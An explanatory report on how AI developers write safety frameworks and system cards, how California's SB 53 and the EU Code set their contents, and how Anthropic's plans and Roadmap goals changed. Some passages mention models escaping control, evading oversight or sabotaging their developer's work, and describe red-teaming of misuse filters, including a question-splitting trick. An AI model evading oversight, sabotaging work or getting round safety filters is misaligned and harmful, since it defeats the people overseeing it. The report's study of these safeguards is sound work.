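# How AI companies disclose safety practices and document governance changes over time

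## The documents in which AI companies describe their safety practices

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models publish documents on how they handle the risk that a model could cause a disaster or help someone cause one. The two basic kinds are the safety framework and the system card. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on severe risks from its most capable models. It sets out which dangers the company tests for, what test results would call for stronger protection, what that protection must be, and who decides. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a report on one model at its release, with test results and the protections the company applied.

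Companies give their frameworks different names. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models). The frameworks cover a narrower range of harms than the word "safety" suggests. The first version of Anthropic's policy (2023) covered only large-scale devastation that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most companies concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act with a high degree of autonomy, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey for which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers.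 The frameworks devote much less space to harms such as unlawful surveillance or non-consensual sexual images.

A framework consists largely of commitments, which are statements that bind a company to a practice. Their wording ranges in strength from "must" to "may". For example, a statement that the company "may" pause its work is a much weaker commitment than a statement that it "must".

System cards contain fewer promises and more results. According to Bengio and colleagues, companies now commonly publish the results of pre-release tests in a system card, along with basic details of how they trained the model and its possible limitations. Some companies have since added two other kinds of report. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. The report gives an overall judgement of the risk and the company's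 reasons for going ahead, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, regard these two elements as the main advance on a system card. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice on AI also write a Model Report on each model for the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them.

### How a threshold works

Frameworks are built around thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that trigger a stated response. The invented example below shows the parts.

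Suppose a company writes a rule for releasing its models. Before each release, it will give volunteers with no laboratory training a planning exercise that stands in for making a dangerous pathogen. With only a search engine, 10 per cent of volunteers complete it. If 30 per cent or more complete it with the model's help, the model has reached "Level 2". The company will release a Level 2 model only if it has two safeguards. One is a misuse filter that stops at least 95 per cent of testers' attempts to get forbidden answers. The other is protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filter.

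The company now tests a new model, and 36 per cent of the volunteers succeed, which puts the model at Level 2. The filter stops 97 per cent of the attempts, which is enough, but the security team will not finish the theft protection until March. The filter is therefore in force, meaning that it operates at the date of the document, while the theft protection is only planned. Under the rule, the company must wait for the theft protection before it releases the model. The model's system card should then report both percentages and describe the theft protection, so that readers can compare them with the rule.

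Bengio and colleagues call a rule of this form an if-then commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two measurements, an indicator of risk (the volunteers' success rate) and an indicator of control (the filter's success rate). When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator has to reach its own. If it cannot, the company should pause development or release until it can. The paper adds that thresholds need a safety margin, since dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. In the invented case, the company might set an alarm at 20 per cent, so that it starts work on the theft protection before any model reaches 30 per cent.

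The test also has to reveal what the model can do, because a model that refuses to answer may still have dangerous knowledge that a clever user could extract. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) therefore calls for running the same tests on each model with and without mitigations. The score without mitigations determines how much security the model needs, and the score with them determines whether OpenAI may release it.

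Real thresholds are seldom as exact as 30 per cent. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, collected the wording of twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy has a weapons threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons. The company decides how much help is significant. Magic and xAI are exceptions, relying much more on standard test scores. The "then" half also varies. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

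Developers sometimes apply stronger safeguards before tests clearly show that a model has passed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues write that several developers did this as a precaution in 2025, reporting that a new model had set off an early warning or that they could not rule out that further testing would show it had passed a threshold.

### From one company's policy to a legal duty

METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A chess program would be at level 1. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2, which covered systems with early signs of dangerous capabilities that were not yet useful to an attacker. Level 3 covered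 systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. Anthropic left level 4 undefined and promised to write the safeguards for it before any model reached level 3. The policy required Anthropic to pause training if its models' capabilities grew faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic rewrote this commitment in February 2026.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a framework that it labelled a beta. The framework tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. A model could score low, medium, high or critical in each. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below after mitigations, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below.

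Google DeepMind introduced its framework on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies how a model could cause severe harm and then determines the minimum capability the model would need to play a part in that harm. Early warning tests are meant to alert the company when a model approaches one of these levels, and the company then applies a mitigation plan.

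Four days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, the practice of three companies became a voluntary international undertaking. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to explain how the company would keep risks below them and what process it would follow if a model exceeded them. "In the extreme", the companies committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. They also agreed to publicly explain any changes to their approach and the reasons for them.

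Four more companies joined later, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. By December 2025, ten months after the French summit, METR counted twelve that had published a framework for severe risks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six of the other eight as having no safety framework at all, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

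Legislators then drew on the frameworks that companies had invented. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. These providers can choose to show compliance by following the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the EU Code), which requires them to give the AI Office a framework. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI proposed a federal system for the United States in June 2026 that would codify SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

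CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares US state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a graded comparison of AI developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The institute still judged that the new texts "have weak teeth", in part because some lacked quantitative thresholds or clear decision-making authority.

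### Why outsiders read them, and what gets in the way

Outsiders cannot watch a company test its model, and they cannot try to steal the weights to test its security. The best substitute is a published document, which records what the company said it would do before anyone knew the test results. Regulators have the most direct use for these documents. Under SB 53, a developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Auditors need written rules to audit against. Investors look for exposure to AI-related risks, and businesses that build a model into their own products want to know what liability they may take on. Campaigners use the documents to argue for stricter rules.

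Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and concluded that the documents may serve better as tools for a company's own thinking than as a means for others to hold it to account. This is a serious objection to relying on them. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" qualify the most important actions, including pausing development, and nobody can check whether a company has followed a rule that lets it either act or not. Still, a reader can compare even a loose rule with the next version and with the company's conduct. To do so, the reader has to know what the text describes, which version applies, and how it relates to the company's other documents, and none of these is easy to establish.

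In an ordinary report, the sentence "we test every model before release" would describe current practice, but in a safety policy it sets a rule, and the tests may not exist yet. For this reason, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change, treats such present-tense sentences as commitments of the strongest kind. Readers of the early frameworks could easily mistake plans for current practice. Dragan and colleagues described Google DeepMind's framework in May 2024 but aimed to have it fully implemented only by early 2025, and some of its central tests were still to come. OpenAI's beta framework contains a completed scorecard, with ratings of "low" and "medium" in each category, under a note warning that the entries are illustrative and reflect no real evaluations. Someone who saw the scorecard without the note, in a slide or a screenshot, could mistake it for a result.

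All twelve frameworks provide for their own revision, which makes sense because the companies wrote them for capabilities that did not yet exist. Zhu collected nine labelled versions of Anthropic's policy, five of xAI's and four of Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's April 2026 update added a new class of threshold, the "Tracked Capability Levels". Some companies publish a changelog, which lists what changed between two versions, or a redline, which is a copy of the new version with every textual change marked. Others publish neither. Many edits are cosmetic, so a reader needs to find the material changes, those that alter how a commitment binds, such as changes to its scope, what triggers it or what follows once it is triggered. A business that chose a supplier in 2024 because of one sentence in its policy may not know whether that sentence still applies.

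Finally, documents written for different readers differ in what they cover, even within one company. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic introduced a second framework to meet legal requirements and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary one. The legal document covered cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats. Two months later, as Williams and Freund record, Anthropic removed all three from the voluntary policy, so a reader of that document alone could conclude that the company had stopped managing them. In May, OpenAI (2026) made a similar division between the Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices beyond what the law requires, and a new Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's framework in California but only the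 public summary of a framework in Europe.

The same word can mean different things at different companies. In the versions of these documents that Bengio and colleagues tabulated in early 2026, several developers had a level called "High", but its consequences differed. OpenAI could release a model at that level with the required safeguards in place, Microsoft would put it through further review and mitigation, and Meta would not release it.

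## What companies are expected to report

Until recently, each AI company decided for itself what to put in its safety framework and system cards. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, and the EU Code, which is part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, now set minimum contents. SB 53 includes a finding that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public. Both texts call for a framework and a report on each new model. SB 53 mostly names topics that a company must address, while the EU Code also specifies what the company must write about many of them and often requires reasons.

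### The contents of a framework

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics. Measure 1.1 of the EU Code lists the contents of a framework. The table shows the two lists side by side.

| Subject | SB 53 | EU Code, Measure 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | How the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice | No separate item, but the whole framework must be "state-of-the-art" |
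| When to test | No separate item | The points in a model's life that trigger lighter tests, with a justification |
| Thresholds | How the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe | The criteria for acceptable risk, including risk tiers, with a justification; estimates of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far |
| Safeguards | How it applies safeguards in response to its assessments | The safeguards that each tier would require, in outline |
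| Decision to proceed | How it reviews assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company | Whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision, and by what process |
| Outside assessment | How it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | No separate item |
| Security of model weights | How it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering | Part of the safeguards for each tier |
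| Incidents | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | No separate item; the Code deals with incidents elsewhere |
| Governance | Internal practices that ensure the company carries all this out | Who is responsible for assessing and reducing risk |
| Internal use | How it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including a model that evades oversight | No separate item, but the framework must take such models into account |
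| Revision | How it revisits the framework and what triggers an update | How it updates the framework and confirms a new version |

The California list requires very little of companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for state legislators just before the final votes, explains that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures but requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company that uses no outside assessors could meet the item on third parties by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' objections.

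One argument for leaving the contents open is that methods of testing AI models change quickly, so a detailed list in a statute could soon be out of date. Anthropic, which supported the bill, includes "flexible transparency standards" among its principles for such laws, with a minimum that every company must meet.

Because companies can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, this flexibility leaves those that make precise commitments with greater legal risk. A company that writes "outside experts will test every model for four weeks" can break that commitment, while one that writes "we engage outside experts where appropriate" has committed to almost nothing. The ten topics don't require competitors to be equally precise. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably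 and in good faith. That rule helps against lies, but less against vague statements, which are seldom false.

The EU Code sets rules for the thresholds themselves to prevent vagueness. Companies must define their risk tiers by what a model can do, make the tiers measurable, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that attackers get around. Measurable tiers need not be numerical, since the Code accepts estimates of risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". This may help explain the missing quantitative thresholds that the Future of Life Institute criticised.

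Under Measure 1.1, a company is also expected to forecast, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company has to give its assumptions. A regulator can then ask whether the safeguards for the next tier will be ready in time and, a year later, compare the forecast with what happened.

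Both lists cover only severe risks, but they differ slightly. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a model that commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The EU Code also covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It adds harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort the beliefs of a large population, as Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies. A framework that omits manipulation could therefore cover every risk on California's list but still fall short of the EU Code.

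### The report on a single model

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report for each model no later than the model's release, and they may include it in a system card. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow their frameworks.

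Neither part mentions safeguards by name. METR reads the last of the four summaries as covering them, because safeguards are among the framework's topics. This reading is sensible, but it means the only public account California requires of a model's safeguards may be a short summary under the heading "other steps". SB 53 also has no separate item for the company's reasons for releasing the model, so a company could report a worrying test result without ever explaining why it considered the risk acceptable.

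Those reasons are central to the Model Report under the EU Code. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 divide the report into five parts.

**Description of the model (7.1).** The company describes the model's design, its training method and data, its capabilities, and how it differs from the company's other models. It also explains how people use the model, including any use in building or overseeing other models. If several versions exist, the company must describe how their risks and safeguards differ. For example, if it offers a version without a biology filter only to approved laboratories, that version would need its own description. The company must also specify how it intends the model to behave: the principles the model should follow, which of them take priority, the topics it should refuse to help with, and the system prompt (the standing instruction the model receives before a user's first message).

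**Reasons for proceeding (7.2).** The company explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including the size of its safety margins. It describes how it reached the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, if a company justifies a release by pointing to its misuse filter, one condition might be that somebody publishes a reliable way around the filter. Writing this down in advance makes it harder for the company to argue later that the discovery changes nothing. With the AI Office's consent, a company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must supply this part without delay.

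**Evidence (7.3).** This is the longest part. The company reports all test results that bear on the severe risks, and explains how it ran and scored each test and how the scores compare with those of humans, where that makes sense. It describes how, and how hard, the testers tried to elicit the model's best performance. It compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at full capability. It also reports the evaluators' access and resources, since two days of testing reveal less than a month. Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends at least twenty business days.

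For each relevant test, the company must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. If a model fails most tasks in a test of hacking skill, a reader of the samples may notice that it refused the tasks or that the testing software crashed. The low score would then reveal little about the model's ability. The samples have to be random because a company that picked its own could leave such cases out.

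If a software fault spoiled 10 per cent of the runs, five random samples would have only a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one spoiled run. With 30 samples, the chance would be 96 per cent. The AI Office's right to request more samples is therefore important.

The company's evidence also has to cover every safety measure it has implemented, how well each one withstands deliberate attempts to defeat it, and what its limitations are. For security, the company names the kinds of attackers it aims to keep out and explains how its measures do so. It also outlines how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

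**External reports (7.4).** The company attaches or links to the available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. It explains why it chose those evaluators or, if it used none, why the Code allowed it to go without them. Readers can then compare the reports with the company's account of them.

**Changes in the wider risk landscape (7.5).** Some discoveries matter beyond the model in question because other developers may make them too. The Code's examples include a new way to improve capabilities, a much more efficient design, and a change that makes a model's written reasoning harder for people to follow.

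### A safeguard described badly and well

A company can put something under every heading and still leave its readers uninformed. The company in the earlier invented example had a misuse filter that stopped 97 per cent of testers' attempts to get forbidden answers. Suppose that it finishes its theft protection, releases the model in March and describes the filter in the system card like this:

> We protect our models with robust, industry-leading classifiers that prevent misuse, and we continually improve them.

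Every word of this could be sincere. But the same sentence would also fit a filter that merely blocks a list of ten words, and no later event could show it to be wrong. Here is a better description of the same filter:

> The biology filter blocks answers that would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. It has run on our older models since 12 January 2026 and covers the new model from its release on 16 March. It does not cover the version that our own researchers use. In February, 20 testers from an outside firm made 1,000 attempts to get forbidden answers, and the filter stopped 970 of them. Most of the 30 successful attempts split one dangerous question into several harmless-looking ones. The testers worked only in English. The head of safeguards is responsible for the filter.

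The second description contains six things that the first lacks.

- **Purpose.** The filter deals with pathogens, so a reader who worries about cyberattacks knows to look for a different safeguard.
- **Models covered.** Customers use the model with the filter and the company's researchers use it without, so the filter does nothing about misuse by an employee.
- **Start date.** If someone reports a dangerous answer from January, the date helps to establish whether the filter failed or was not yet running.
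- **Test of effectiveness.** The reader learns who made the attempts, how many they made and how many succeeded.
- **Known limits.** The filter has a weakness against split questions, and nobody has tested it in other languages.
- **Owner.** A regulator or customer knows whom to ask, and the company's staff know whose job it is to repair the filter.

The test result of 97 per cent is less safe than it sounds, because a user can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 3 per cent chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 78 per cent chance of getting at least one forbidden answer (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and a company may ban a user long before the fiftieth. Still, because repeated attempts can succeed, a company should also report whether it detects them and how quickly it acts.

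The EU Code would require much of what the better description contains. The Model Report must cover the safeguard, how well it withstands attack, its limits, and any differences between versions of the model. Measures 1.1 and 7.1 to 7.5 do not require a start date or a named owner for each safeguard, since the Code assigns responsibility for whole processes. The vague description does not appear to violate any of SB 53's requirements.

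### How the duties become a document

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives companies that have never written a framework a model to copy. Written from the point of view of an imaginary developer, it draws mainly on the EU Code and, since the November 2025 version, also on SB 53. METR coloured each passage by origin so that readers can distinguish legal requirements from good practices that METR added, and many footnotes quote the provision on which a sentence is based.

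The EU Code requires measurable tiers, with safeguards for each. For cyberattacks, for example, METR's first tier covers models that could carry out damaging attacks by themselves, at no greater cost than human experts. METR makes this measurable by requiring that the model succeed half of the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The second tier uses challenges that would take the expert 40 hours.

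METR then sets safeguards for each stage of the model's life. Before the imaginary company develops a first-tier model, it must have security that keeps most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before release, it must check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities, monitor use for signs of crime, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. For a second-tier model, the company must protect against sophisticated state attackers and limit the most dangerous abilities to carefully vetted users. A reader who finds "50 per cent on eight-hour challenges" in a system card can look up which safeguards the company should have had in place.

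The danger from chemical and biological weapons is harder to put into a single number, so METR uses a comparison. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had each concluded that their model might have reached a similar threshold. METR's imaginary company therefore presumes that any model with similar scores on the relevant tests has reached it too, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, suggests otherwise. This avoids a dispute over how much help is "significant", but it ties the threshold to judgements that three companies made as a precaution.

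METR left some passages of its sample for the company to complete. The sample suggests running lighter tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, after each later phase of training, and before the model gets new tools. An instruction next to this list reads "Add justification for chosen trigger points". The forecast of when a model will pass the next tier has blanks for early, middle and late estimates. In the August 2025 version, METR also left the threshold for harmful manipulation blank. Filling these gaps requires a company's own judgement, so they are a good place for a reader to start when examining a finished framework. A company could copy most of the rest without having thought about its own models. METR does not believe that the sample reduces risks to an acceptable level, and warns that it may not fully comply with either text.

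The sample is most useful on internal use, where SB 53 gives companies the least guidance. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, normally every three months. The law does not specify what the assessment should examine. METR proposes that it cover, among other things:

- how many employees can use unreleased models, and which teams they belong to
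- what work the models do inside the company, and who or what supervises them
- examples of worrying behaviour, including behaviour that the company later trained away
- security breaches and what the company did about them
- whether the company expects unusually fast progress in the next three months

Only the state will see these summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their internal-use assessments, but legislators replaced this requirement with confidential summaries, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The public can still read a company's framework, which explains how it approaches the risk from internal use.

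### What companies may leave out

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. The better description of the biology filter gives attackers a useful hint, which is to split the question. Samples from a test on biological weapons may include dangerous instructions. An account of a model's design and training could give competitors the results of expensive research. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a METR essay that calls for more transparency about unreleased models, concedes that companies need not share everything, because transparency sometimes reduces security.

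These reasons do not apply equally to every detail. A description of a working attack can help an attacker, but the date a filter started running, the models it covers and the name of the responsible office are of very little use to one. Security concerns therefore do not justify a company leaving out the whole entry.

SB 53 deals with the problem by letting a company redact passages to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. In the invented system card, the company could delete the sentence about split questions and write: "We have removed the method behind most of the successful attempts, because it would help people evade the filter." Readers would still know that 30 attempts succeeded and that most of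 them used the same method.

The rule has two weaknesses. The company has to explain a redaction only as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, so the explanation may lack detail. The rule also does not require the company to show the redacted passage to anyone, which makes trade secret claims difficult to challenge.

The EU Code instead requires different documents for the AI Office and the public. The AI Office receives the full framework and the full Model Report, and a company may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it. Companies have to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may omit anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The public summary of a Model Report needs to contain only high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards, so the random samples,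 the full justification for release and the details of the evaluators' access may never become public. The Code produces a far more informative report than SB 53 does, but most people have to rely on the AI Office to assess it properly.

Some companies have tried a third approach, in which an outsider reads the redacted passages and reports on them. Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work omitted text that could aid misuse or was commercially sensitive. The company showed the complete version to METR and an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR made this a standing rule in its sample framework.

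METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studies the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It opens by stating that, except where noted, METR knew of no further redacted information from these companies that was important to its conclusions. Readers cannot verify this, but they learn that someone outside the companies has considered whether the missing material would change the findings. SB 53 does not require such a statement, so in California it depends on whether a company invites an outsider to review the material.

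## Telling safeguards in force from safeguards planned

A detailed description of a safeguard can lead readers to overestimate a company's protection if they cannot tell whether the safeguard is in force yet. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for its level 3 safeguards, known as ASL-3. They included four layers of defence against misuse: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring, and a procedure for responding to new attacks. Anthropic called the description non-binding and activated the protections seven months later, in May 2025.

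In the same announcement, Anthropic listed 17 kinds of security control that it planned to implement and said that many of them were "already in place", without identifying which. It phrased the entries as instructions, such as one to install fake model weights as bait for intruders, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the bait existed in October 2024. Anthropic had some reason to be vague, since a list of missing controls would help a thief. But it could have said how many of the 17 were in place without revealing which were missing.

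Readers can also make the opposite mistake of treating every plan as a promise and punishing every missed date. A company that publishes ten plans and carries out eight would then look worse than one that publishes none. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gives some evidence that this discourages ambitious plans. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had thought about revisions the way its critics do. Karnofsky had an interest in making this argument because he was defending his own revision, but other companies' lawyers could easily reach the same conclusion.

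### Plans under the EU Code and SB 53

The EU Code requires a company's framework to describe, at a high level, the "implemented and planned" measures by which the company follows the Code's safety chapter, including incident procedures, filters and security. However, Measure 1.1 does not explicitly require the company to label each measure as implemented or planned, or to give a date for the planned ones.

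The Model Report separates existing safeguards from planned ones more clearly. The company describes the safeguards it has already implemented and, separately, any new or materially updated ones it intends to implement for future versions and more advanced models. Companies normally have to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, so the AI Office can compare two reports to see whether the planned safeguards have been implemented. Exceptions apply, for instance, if the model's abilities have not changed or the company will release a more capable model within a month.

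The EU Code also gives some protection to companies that change their plans. In a recital (an introductory passage that guides interpretation of the Code), signatories recognise that the AI Office will treat information about their future developments as "subject to change", so a company can report a plan without guaranteeing it. The recital does not cover safeguards the company reports as implemented.

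A company must also assess its own framework at least once a year, list any cases in which it did not follow the framework, and explain why (Measure 1.3). The assessment may mention a missed plan. But neither this rule nor the rule on updating Model Reports (Measure 7.6) requires a company to report what became of each earlier plan.

SB 53 does not distinguish between present and planned safeguards. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of the law on frameworks and transparency reports, requires a large developer's framework to cover "applying mitigations" and has no separate category for planned ones. The transparency report on a model covers steps "taken", so it excludes steps that are only planned.

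Suppose a company writes in its framework, "We will add a second filter by June", and finishes it in August. California could argue that the company failed to comply with its framework. The company could answer that the sentence truthfully described its intentions at the time. The section does not settle the question. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to delete the date or move the plan into a document with no legal force.

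### What Anthropic will do alone and what it recommends to others

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the company's commitment to pause and divided safeguards between two columns of a table. For each capability threshold, one column gives "our plan as a company", which Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and the other gives "ambitious industry-wide recommendations", which Anthropic will promote but does not commit to following alone.

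Anthropic's own plan differs most from its recommendation to the industry at the threshold for models that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development, and assessments of how its models behave. The recommendation is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including the most powerful states, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. According to the policy, this would probably take security at about level 4 (SL4) on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft of the weights by state-level attackers. Someone who searched the policy for "SL4" could easily but wrongly conclude that Anthropic has such security or has promised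 it.

The column with Anthropic's own plans includes safeguards that are already in force. For models that could help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic "will maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, which have existed since 2025. But Anthropic had yet to carry out most of the plans listed for automated research when it published the table. An appendix lists further commitments that apply only if Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

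Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, keeps this structure. By then Anthropic had rewritten several thresholds, including the one for new types of chemical and biological weapons, but had not changed its own planned response to that threshold. A planned safeguard can therefore start to apply at a different point even though its description stays the same.

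### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's more detailed plans are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates that the policy requires it to maintain. The policy describes the goals as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress", not as hard commitments. Anthropic logs each change, archives the old wording, and for some goals states how confident it is of success. The table shows the eight original goals and their status after the 19 October 2026 update.

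| Goal | First target date | State on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three "moonshot" security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March |
| Publish proposals for managing AI risks across the industry | 1 July 2026 | Considered complete on 8 July |
| Keep Claude's constitution up to date and check training and models against it | 1 October 2026 | Retired |
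| Find ways around the weapons filters at least as well as outside testers do together | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and analyse all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

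On 19 October, Anthropic (2026) also added two policy goals. It aims to publish a proposal on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies by 15 December 2026. By 15 January 2027, it will publish a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it decided against one.

A company can meet a safety goal without adding a safeguard. On 2 April, Anthropic announced that it had "achieved two of the goals we had set for our AI safety work". It had started two research projects and finished an internal report. Both achievements may lead to better protection, but neither put a safeguard into operation. Anthropic had promised to follow the report by either setting a new goal or announcing that it would not set one. In May it announced that it would not, saying that it was already running a major project on data retention and did not need a public deadline to advance it.

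Anthropic then set goals for the two research projects. In one, it would explore how its main work could run under extreme security, such as on isolated networks, and would complete an inventory of the necessary components by 15 May. In the other, it would build a prototype by 30 September that could prove which set of weights had produced a given output. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the inventory deadline to 30 September to put the resources into its general list of security improvements. The Roadmap of that date (Anthropic, 2026) originally gave the new deadline as 15 September in one place, and the company corrected the error in July.

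In October, Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the first project. It had made the inventory and built prototype environments, but had not focused on physical security, which the project description also mentioned. Anthropic's archive, *Previous goals* (2026), lists both projects as "Completed September 30, 2026". The full explanation appears underneath, but a reader who looks only at the status line will miss what Anthropic left out.

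"Retired" is a poor label for Anthropic's goal on Claude's constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave, because the goal's parts had different outcomes. Anthropic kept the document up to date and public, and assessed its models against it. It tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data, because the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed.

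Anthropic gave the best evidence for the goal on its weapons filters. In February it set a test that required its internal methods to find more substantial weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find ways around the filters. By October it had compared an automated system with the bounty participants on eight questions across three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounty. These results show that Anthropic became much better at finding weaknesses in its filters, but not how many remained, which someone relying on the filters would want to know.

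A page with a careful log can still contain old information. In the October Roadmap, the section "Today's capabilities and mitigations" is still dated 22 February 2026. A later passage still lists the measures for upholding the constitution among the goals Anthropic expects to have met by the time AI can automate research, although the company had just retired that goal.

### Are graded goals better than firm commitments?

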